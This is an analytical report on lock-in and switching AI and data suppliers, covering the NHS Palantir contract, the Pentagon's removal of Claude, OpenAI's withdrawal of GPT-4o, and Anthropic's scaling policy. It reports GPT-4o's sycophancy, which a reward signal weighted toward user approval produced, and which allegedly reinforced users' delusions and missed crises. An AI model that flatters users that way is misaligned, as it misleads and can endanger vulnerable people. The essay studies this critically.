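The government's case for the platform rests largely on how widely the NHS uses it. Gill told the committee in June that it was live in 139 trusts, that 170 trusts and 35 care boards had signed up, and that it had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures. Bhayat said that 117 of the 134 acute trusts, which treat physical illness, were benefiting from it by the end of March, against a contractual target of 100. He also said staff had used the platform to set up vaccination programmes within weeks. According to an MP at the hearing, an earlier minister had put the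 possible benefit at up to £2.4bn over time.

NHS England adds that the programme received a "Green" rating in July 2025, as did only 14 percent of major government programmes. This was a considerable achievement for a health service whose earlier national IT programme, as Scobie put it, "did not end well". But a Green rating only indicates that a project is on track, not that patients are better off because of it or that the NHS could leave.

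Scobie said nobody yet knew what would have happened without the platform. Hennessy explained that obvious measures, such as the length of waiting lists, could mislead because the lists include people who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. Software that removes these people shortens the list without getting anyone else treated sooner, and some trusts already had other software that could do this.

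Critics have challenged the figures too. Hegarty says that NHS England has admitted it cannot show cause and effect. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the system had not used it, according to replies to freedom of information requests. It adds that the minister who announced the extension repeated a figure that the Office for Statistics Regulation had called misleading. At the hearing, an MP cited a *Financial Times* article reporting that performance had worsened at about a third of trusts. But those trusts might have done even worse without the platform, so this figure has the same weakness as the government's, and the evidence neither proves nor disproves a benefit.

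Two parliamentary committees nevertheless wanted the contract to end. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology suppliers. The committee wanted an in-house replacement or a British provider, and argued that nobody should treat lock-in as inevitable.

Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reports that the health committee then asked the government to find an alternative in time for spring 2027, for the sake of public confidence. The committee sent its letter in July 2026, which left about eight months, although it had just heard that the previous procurement took more than 15. Neither committee's case depended entirely on whether the software worked. Even a useful platform might be a poor choice if patients stop trusting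 the NHS with their data. Good Law Project says that more than 60,000 people had opted out of medical research over privacy concerns by September.

NHS England commissioned an independent evaluation only in February 2026, almost two years after the contract began. Coleman suggested this timing meant officials had already decided to extend. Bhayat denied it, and Scobie suspected the award had taken longer than planned. The final report is due in 2029, so ministers made the extension decision without it. Unless the evaluators publish findings earlier, the NHS will also have to design the next tender without them.

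### The decision of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's contract would continue until 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, reports that a formal tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The tender will emphasise open standards and make more room for British technology, though foreign firms will be able to bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir would be among them.

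Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the review had found switching within four months too disruptive. Hegarty called that reasoning "nonsense", because the contract already obliged Palantir to provide up to two years of bridging support. He had a point, since ministers only needed to start looking for a replacement by March 2027 and could use the bridging support until they found one.

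Two years of that support would have lasted until March 2029, when the extension also ends, so the NHS would have depended on Palantir for the same length of time either way. But if ministers had let the contract expire, they could have started the tender at once, and Palantir's main task would have been to help with the handover. Under the extension, Palantir remains an ordinary supplier, trusts can keep expanding their use of the platform, and the tender starts at least seven months later.

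Ministers could reply that an extension is less disruptive. Thompson had warned that "the benefits will stop as we exit", since the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while a new one caught up. But if ministers keep to the 2029 date, the extension only delays that slowdown. It also matters whether bridging support would have cost more or less than the extension, and Hegarty gives no price for that support.

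The cost of switching, and the lack of preparation that could have reduced it, explain the decision to extend the contract better than self-justification does. NHS England awarded the contract in 2023 under a Conservative government, and the Labour government that extended it had inherited it. Three different ministers answered for the platform in Parliament in 2026 alone. New decision-makers are supposed to find it easier to abandon an earlier choice, but these had no replacement ready.

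Gill had told the committee that the NHS was not locked in to Palantir, but Hegarty thought it now was. The NHS clearly depends on the company, but lock-in also requires that a different first choice would have been better. Greater Manchester's own system suggests that this is true for some care boards. Nobody has shown that it is true for hospitals that previously ran their waiting lists on spreadsheets, and for them the platform may have been the best choice available.

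Among campaigners, Good Law Project treated the 2029 end date as a victory, while Doctors' Association UK called the extension a missed opportunity. Hegarty reports that Palantir's chief lobbyist had emailed MPs about how the company would use the two-year extension to position itself for future contracts. Palantir will have an advantage if it bids, since it will have worked with NHS data for more than seven years by the time the tender opens.

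An 18-month tender has to begin by the end of September 2027 to finish by March 2029, and that would still leave no time to move hospitals to a new system unless the 18 months include the move. Good Law Project says the transition process begins in January 2027, so the NHS could use the months before the tender to map its connections to Foundry and test a move. If the NHS waits for a winning bidder before planning the exit, as Thompson suggested, ministers will probably need bridging support or another extension in 2029.

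## The Pentagon and Claude: removing a model after a dispute

British ministers kept Palantir partly because they had no replacement ready. The US Department of Defense had the same problem earlier in 2026 but still ordered out its supplier, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic. American forces were about to use Anthropic's family of large language models, Claude, in a war against Iran. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed about six months to remove Claude and took a little over seven. The dispute was over what the military could use Claude for, not how well it worked.

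### How Claude reached the classified networks

Software must pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified military network. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir, the company behind the NHS platform, hosted Claude inside the secure networks. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running there.

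Claude began as an addition to software that people already used. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that it worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not set off a weapon. It summarised large amounts of unsorted material for analysts. It worked inside programs including the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that analyses intelligence for armed forces and helps them choose targets.

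People then built other tools on Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story, describes developers who had made their own agents (programs that work through a task in several steps) to search huge collections of data. Many staff wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Maven relied on prompts and workflows made with it.

All of this was reasonable as long as Anthropic and the department kept agreeing on what Claude could be used for. That forecast was unstated, and the contract already gave a reason to doubt it. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. The arrangement would last only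 if the department never insisted on being allowed to use Claude for either.

A pilot program could not have tested this forecast, because the department could not have learned from using Claude what its leaders would demand a year later.

### The dispute of February 2026

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not give up its prohibitions on mass surveillance and on weapons that choose when to fire without human approval. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought mass surveillance could violate civil rights and that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, which could endanger troops and civilians.

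The department replied that the law and the military should settle such questions. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), it refused to let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official made the more practical argument that it was often unclear what the two prohibitions covered, and that the department could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

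The department had little financial leverage. Its contract was worth up to $200m, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), while Anthropic's annual revenue was $14bn. Even the full $200m, paid in a single year, would have been only about 1.4 percent of that revenue. The department also needed time to replace Claude. The official who threatened to end the relationship said there would have to be "an orderly replacement", and an official described rival models as "just behind".

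On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, called the step unprecedented. Amodei argued that the law behind it was typically reserved for foreign adversaries.

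Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and set a six-month period for handing its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer instructed staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most.

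### What removal required

Changing the model itself was easy, but the work around it took months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine put the time needed at minutes.

The department had to find out where Claude was being used, both in its own systems and in its contractors' work. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest American companies used Claude. In March the department told contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to start phasing them out. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory was still telling its contractors to search their systems for these products and remove them by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which relays a report by Breaking Defense. Engineers then had to disconnect each integration separately.

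The Pentagon found a willing replacement within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks. But OpenAI's models had to pass security reviews before they could run on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then in use against Iran. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI on classified systems.

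Security approval protects whichever supplier gets it first. Anthropic already had it, while a rival with an equally good model still had to spend months getting permission to run it. Meanwhile, the customer could only keep Claude or do without. The dispute led many companies to seek approval at once. Tyler Sweatt runs Second Front, a firm that helps others meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks. He said in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) that demand had risen massively since the designation.

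Unlike most steps in switching suppliers, however, approval can happen before a dispute begins. If approval took four months and moving the work took another three, a customer that started after a dispute would need seven months to leave, while one that had already approved a standby supplier would need three.

Users also lost what they had built and learned. Developers had to give up their custom agents, and some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The people who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. One official told Air Force Times that the change was wasteful. Kahn pointed out that every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and that people who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers to check. With a new model, they might look for Claude's mistakes and miss different ones. She therefore expected a slightly higher risk of automation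 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, while the replacements were new.

### Claude in the war with Iran

Hegseth made his announcement on the eve of the war, and the military kept using Claude during it. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven, which included Claude, was helping American forces find and rank targets in real time. The military intended to keep using Claude until it could phase in a replacement.

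*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites similar reporting by CBS News. Hegseth's order allowed up to six months of continued service, so the episode is better evidence of dependence than of the disobedience the title suggests. Leaders who had just called Anthropic a security risk preferred to use its model in combat rather than fight without it, though any armed force would hesitate to change its software in the first week of a war.

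Some users of the same system stopped using Claude much sooner. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that Colonel Arlon Smith told them on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. A service can drop a model quickly if it has built little on the model or can manage without it for a while, and either may have been true of the Marines.

### The timetable

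| Date in 2026 | Stage of the removal |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation and a handover of up to six months |
| 6 March | The chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| June | The department is testing replacements on classified systems |
| 2 September | The 180 days run out |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
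| 5 October | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Claude |

The official, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, expected to finish removing Claude by the end of September. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays the BBC's explanation that the Pentagon missed its August target because of the number of systems that contained Claude. When the BBC published its report, 220 days had passed since Hegseth's announcement, and the removal was 33 days over the 180-day limit.

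Michael did not say whether his 90 percent referred to systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10 percent took less than four weeks, although the last part of a software project is often the hardest.

Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But 吳 reports that several sources told the BBC that Claude remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. The reports from March had placed Claude's work on Iran inside Maven.

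Both accounts could be true if the late use was in another system, or if most Maven users had moved and a few had not. Michael was speaking on the record about a programme he knew well, but he had also led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in describing a smooth exit. The BBC's sources were anonymous and less specific about which system was involved. It is uncertain whether Claude was still in Maven in late September, although the department was clearly still using it somewhere.

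### From one supplier to several

Michael told reporters that, whatever happened with Anthropic, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model." He argued that the leading model changes from month to month, and that the department would have been just as badly placed if its only supplier had fallen behind. Relying on one model had rested on a second unstated forecast, that the best model of late 2024 would remain good enough.

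The department now buys from several companies. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Generals have also been calling much smaller firms, including the 19-person Smack Technologies.

According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He was comparing new models with whichever version of Claude those users had worked with before, so some of the improvement may reflect a few months of progress across the industry. Another official told Vincent that twenty minutes with a private Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the models either, because the official blamed missing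 features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the models on GenAI.mil.

Having several suppliers protects the department if one refuses a use or falls behind, but it helps less if each task comes to depend on a single model again. Michael said the models suited different missions. If staff build one workflow around ChatGPT and another around Grok, losing either company would still halt part of the work. A second supplier is an alternative for a task only after someone has tried the task on that supplier's model.

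Having more suppliers also does not settle what the military may do with their models. OpenAI initially accepted the department's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. The forecast that the military and its suppliers will keep agreeing therefore still matters, although a single disagreement would now do less damage.

The department also kept Maven. The replacement models could run in Palantir's software, and users kept a familiar interface, which probably made Claude easier to remove. Replacing Palantir itself would be much harder, and the dispute did not test whether the department could do it.

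### The court cases

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the cases went to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the wider measures against the company, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the department free to choose another supplier.

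On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one. It upheld the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

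On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

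A victory for Anthropic would remove the label but might not bring Claude back. The administration is divided about the company. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes how the Pentagon held to its position in September after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Path dependence once favoured Claude but now works against it. Even if the Pentagon changed its mind, it would have to reinstall Claude and retrain people who had by then adapted to other models.

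### How strong the lock-in was

There is good evidence that dependence delayed the exit. The department used Claude in a war after ordering its removal, needed more than a month to begin replacing it there, and missed its own deadline. But the lock-in may have been modest, since the department removed the model from classified systems in about seven months, whereas a senior NHS official expected a change of data platform to take one to three years.

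The exit took seven months, but it may still have been expensive or disruptive. The department could have finished quickly by spending heavily on duplicate systems and staff time, or by accepting worse work for a while, as the return to Excel suggests it sometimes did.

Conditions also favoured a fast exit. Several rivals had comparable models and wanted the work. The order came from the president and the defence secretary, and one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this." Career incentives usually discourage managers from abandoning a disappointing system. A customer with a weaker motive or fewer alternatives might have taken much longer to leave, or given up trying.

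Part of the delay was deliberate and had little to do with technical difficulty. In March one federal agency's chief information officer planned to "slow-roll" the phase-out in the hope of a settlement, and contractors wondered whether to stop using Claude in a way that would let them resume quickly. If an order has a fair chance of being reversed, waiting has option value because it may save the cost of removing a model and then reinstalling it.

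Whether the department was locked in depends largely on how much it gained by leaving. If Hegseth was right that Anthropic's restrictions could make operations fail, the gain was large and probably justified a difficult exit. But if the restrictions would rarely have affected anything the military needed to do, leaving may have done the department more harm than good. In that case, it would have been locked in under the definition used here, even though it left.

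Integration made Claude more expensive to remove, as it did for the city council's system, but it also made keeping Claude more worrying, because a supplier the Pentagon distrusted had become part of its intelligence work. The appeals court's majority identified the "continued integration of Claude" into the department's systems as the security risk. Deep dependence can therefore give a customer a reason to leave once it stops trusting the supplier, even though it makes leaving harder.

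The case is weak evidence about escalation of commitment because poor performance did not cause this exit. Hegseth could blame Anthropic without admitting a mistake of his own. His department showed that it could replace a model on classified networks under strong political pressure, but the case does not show whether it would give up a model that worked less well than promised if no senior leader wanted it gone.

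## GPT-4o: withdrawing a model that users were attached to

OpenAI wanted to withdraw GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025, but some of its customers wanted to keep it. In the Pentagon's case, the customer was the one trying to get rid of the model. OpenAI had no trouble undoing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but when it removed the whole model in August, it gave in to protests about a day later. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests.

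### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such an update. The model produces answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and the use of recent information. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

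Suppose, as an illustration, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w in the total, the scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher once w, the weight on what users like, exceeds one third. If two changes each added 0.2 to that weight and OpenAI tested them separately, both would pass, because the honest answer would still lead by 0.74 to 0.66. Together, they would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.72 to 0.68.

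OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those it ran before a launch tracked sycophancy, for which Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back daily, which had become an important measure of success at the company.

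The warnings came from staff who had talked to the model. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the update on 25 April, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

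Users complained at once that ChatGPT was praising absurd ideas. On Sunday night, two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The earlier version was ready to run in the same product, and the new one had been out too briefly for anyone to build much on it.

The rollback removed only part of the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because the company could not restore an older version's manner without also losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default for another three months.

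### The switch to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period and that old conversations opened in the new model. Only developers kept access, through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models. The company wanted to remove a confusing menu of models. Many people had never changed the default model, so they had missed a year of improvements.

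Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that OpenAI had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade. The forecast was reasonable if users cared mainly about capability, since GPT-5 was better at coding and often faster. But many users found it cold, and some had built routines around the old models. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a subscriber who had used GPT-4o for ideas, another model for logic and a third for writing, and who cancelled. It also quotes users who wrote about GPT-4o as a dead friend or a lost partner.

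Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for subscribers, and all paying users had it by 12 August. He wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, according to NE Herald. He also said that suddenly removing models people depended on for work was a mistake.

Altman thought very few users had one-sided emotional bonds with a model, which he called parasocial relationships. But Futurism reports that he told reporters hundreds of millions of others "did get very used to" how ChatGPT responded to them. OpenAI had therefore overlooked habit as well as attachment in its forecast.

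### Attachment as a switching cost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they are poor evidence of how common dependence or attachment was among ChatGPT's users, but better evidence of how the change hurt the people who objected to it.

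People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and written prompts to suit them, much as Pentagon staff had built agents on Claude. With enough notice, they could probably have rebuilt most of this on another model. Attachment to a model is harder to transfer. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Paying for retraining, as an employer can when a typist changes keyboards, would not have made GPT-5 a replacement for Rui.

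Some attached users managed to switch. Stern heard from several people, including some in romantic relationships with ChatGPT, who thought little had changed because its memory feature had preserved shared jokes and favourite phrases. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* describes a Texas teacher who moved her companion's memories to Claude. Users were attached partly to a stored history, which they can sometimes move to another model, and partly to GPT-4o's manner, which did not transfer.

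OpenAI's abrupt withdrawal of GPT-4o may have added to the resistance. Of the 31 posts in Lai's sample that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52 percent) also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts. The group is small, and complaining that a company forced something on you is already close to claiming a right. Still, a longer transition would at least have removed the complaint that users had no choice.

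In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest until March 2026, collected 61,846 posts and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent the model's style and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3 percent of all posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. These percentages are rough, because Wu checked the classification on just 200 posts, and only for the reasons. But they fit Lai's finding that few protesters discussed moving elsewhere.

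OpenAI's methods encouraged this attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the company trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. A company that also favours versions people return to every day will tend to choose the ones they find hardest to give up. A high return rate may therefore be an early sign that users will find it hard to switch, although people also return to a product because it is useful.

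By August 2025, GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI could restore the model within a day, but it had no comparable way to undo the habits users had formed with it. A series of small decisions about how warm the model should sound had produced a group of customers who would campaign against its removal.

### Whether OpenAI was right to bring it back

Restoring GPT-4o may simply have been good service. OpenAI's tests had missed something important in April, so the company had reason to listen when users valued something the tests did not measure. Subscribers said they needed more time to move creative work and other uses to other models, and OpenAI used their comments to make later models warmer and easier to customise. Keeping GPT-4o available also let the company learn more about what people wanted before deciding whether to retire it.

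Attachment is not necessarily harmful, either. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told Sources that people who assume it is harmful usually have strong social networks. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that labs should let users control which model they use, or at least tell them which one is answering.

But GPT-4o carried risks for some of the people most likely to miss it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each. An automated judge scored the answers out of 10.

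| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. Their experiment cannot establish that, because ten scripted messages do not reproduce a year of shared history and GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation. The scores for recognising a crisis matter more to the decision to withdraw GPT-4o. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

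In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This let OpenAI keep the model while limiting the danger, but it gave users a new complaint. In about a fifth of the #keep4o posts that made a demand, users objected to this or other changes to the model's behaviour.

On balance, bringing GPT-4o back for a time was defensible, but OpenAI did so on poor terms. Altman said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. As an exit criterion, this lacked a threshold or date and ignored harm, so a dangerous model could have stayed available as long as enough people used it. In October he promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. A six-month extension announced in August would have given users the same time to adapt without OpenAI making a promise it later broke.

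### The retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had said the previous August that users would get "plenty of notice", but they got 15 days. OpenAI gave about three months' notice for the original GPT-5 models, which it retired on the same day, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

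OpenAI explained that newer models now offered what people had liked and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Some sources got 800,000 by using weekly users, which suit a daily figure less well.

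The 0.1 percent figure is a weak measure of how much people wanted GPT-4o, because it also reflects OpenAI's restrictions. Free users could not choose the model, and the company was already diverting some conversations away from it. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials gave a further reason for the retirement in internal meetings, saying they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models.

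More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and protesters flooded the live chat when Altman appeared on a podcast. Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o at home through the API, but this was an imperfect substitute because OpenAI removed the API version closest to ChatGPT's on 17 February. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024 and lacked the 2025 updates.

This time OpenAI did not back down.

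| | April 2025 update | August 2025 removal | February 2026 retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | 3 days | 15 months | 21 months |
| Notice | None | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | The March version | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Result | Completed | Reversed for paying users | Completed |

The last attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded, though it should have been the hardest if time in use were all that mattered. By then, most users had moved to other models, the replacement was warmer, and people had at least some warning. OpenAI also faced lawsuits that made keeping GPT-4o more costly. Any of these could explain the outcome, but one company's experience is not enough to separate their effects.

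### The lawsuits

In early February 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. Some of the claims allege that GPT-4o isolated users and reinforced their delusions. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released the model early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The Japanese AI incident list 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう records those seven suits as ongoing (*OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*).

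On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. On 27 October the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over advice that they say helped her stop taking her medication. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. These newer cases concern ChatGPT but do not necessarily involve GPT-4o.

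Outside the courts, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Other users credit GPT-4o with saving their lives, including a man in Arizona who says it talked him out of suicide. These cases can't show whether the model did more harm than good, because nobody knows what would have happened to these people without it. But the reports of harm gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw GPT-4o that was unrelated to how many people used it.

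### How laboratories retire models

OpenAI gives organisations more time than individuals. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after other users lost it. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large customers can also turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI promises to notify developers before it removes a model from the API. An OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2025) said the company did not want to force developers to change models every few months.

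ChatGPT's individual users face frequent model changes. OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. Rapid replacement gives people less time to become attached to a model, but it also means they have to adjust their prompts and routines more often. Daring Fireball argues that paying customers can reasonably expect notice, but not permanent access.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic can therefore bring back a retired model if it later finds a good reason to. But the promise does not give users continued access, so it does little to make switching models easier for them. Some #keep4o protesters asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. That would have let them keep the model for good, but OpenAI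 could never have withdrawn it, because nobody can recall published weights.

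## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a stopping rule that was rewritten

When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, Sam Altman said only that the company would watch usage, which left it free to keep or drop the model at any time. Anthropic had tried to restrict itself more with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy was a voluntary set of rules about when Anthropic would have to stop training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise in February 2026. That November it announced that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, but the announcement did not require it to stop training or releasing models.

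### The promise of 2023

The policy was an exit criterion for a whole line of development rather than for one product. Anthropic described levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Models at the time needed only ASL-2. More dangerous ones would need ASL-3, with stronger protection against theft and misuse. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient protection.

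Such a promise can be useful even if it never causes a pause. When engineers know that a missing safeguard will hold up the next model, they have a reason to build that safeguard, and other departments have a reason to help. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered this pressure one of its main purposes. He later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite. He says that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal, although many people outside the company, and some inside it, took the promise at face value.

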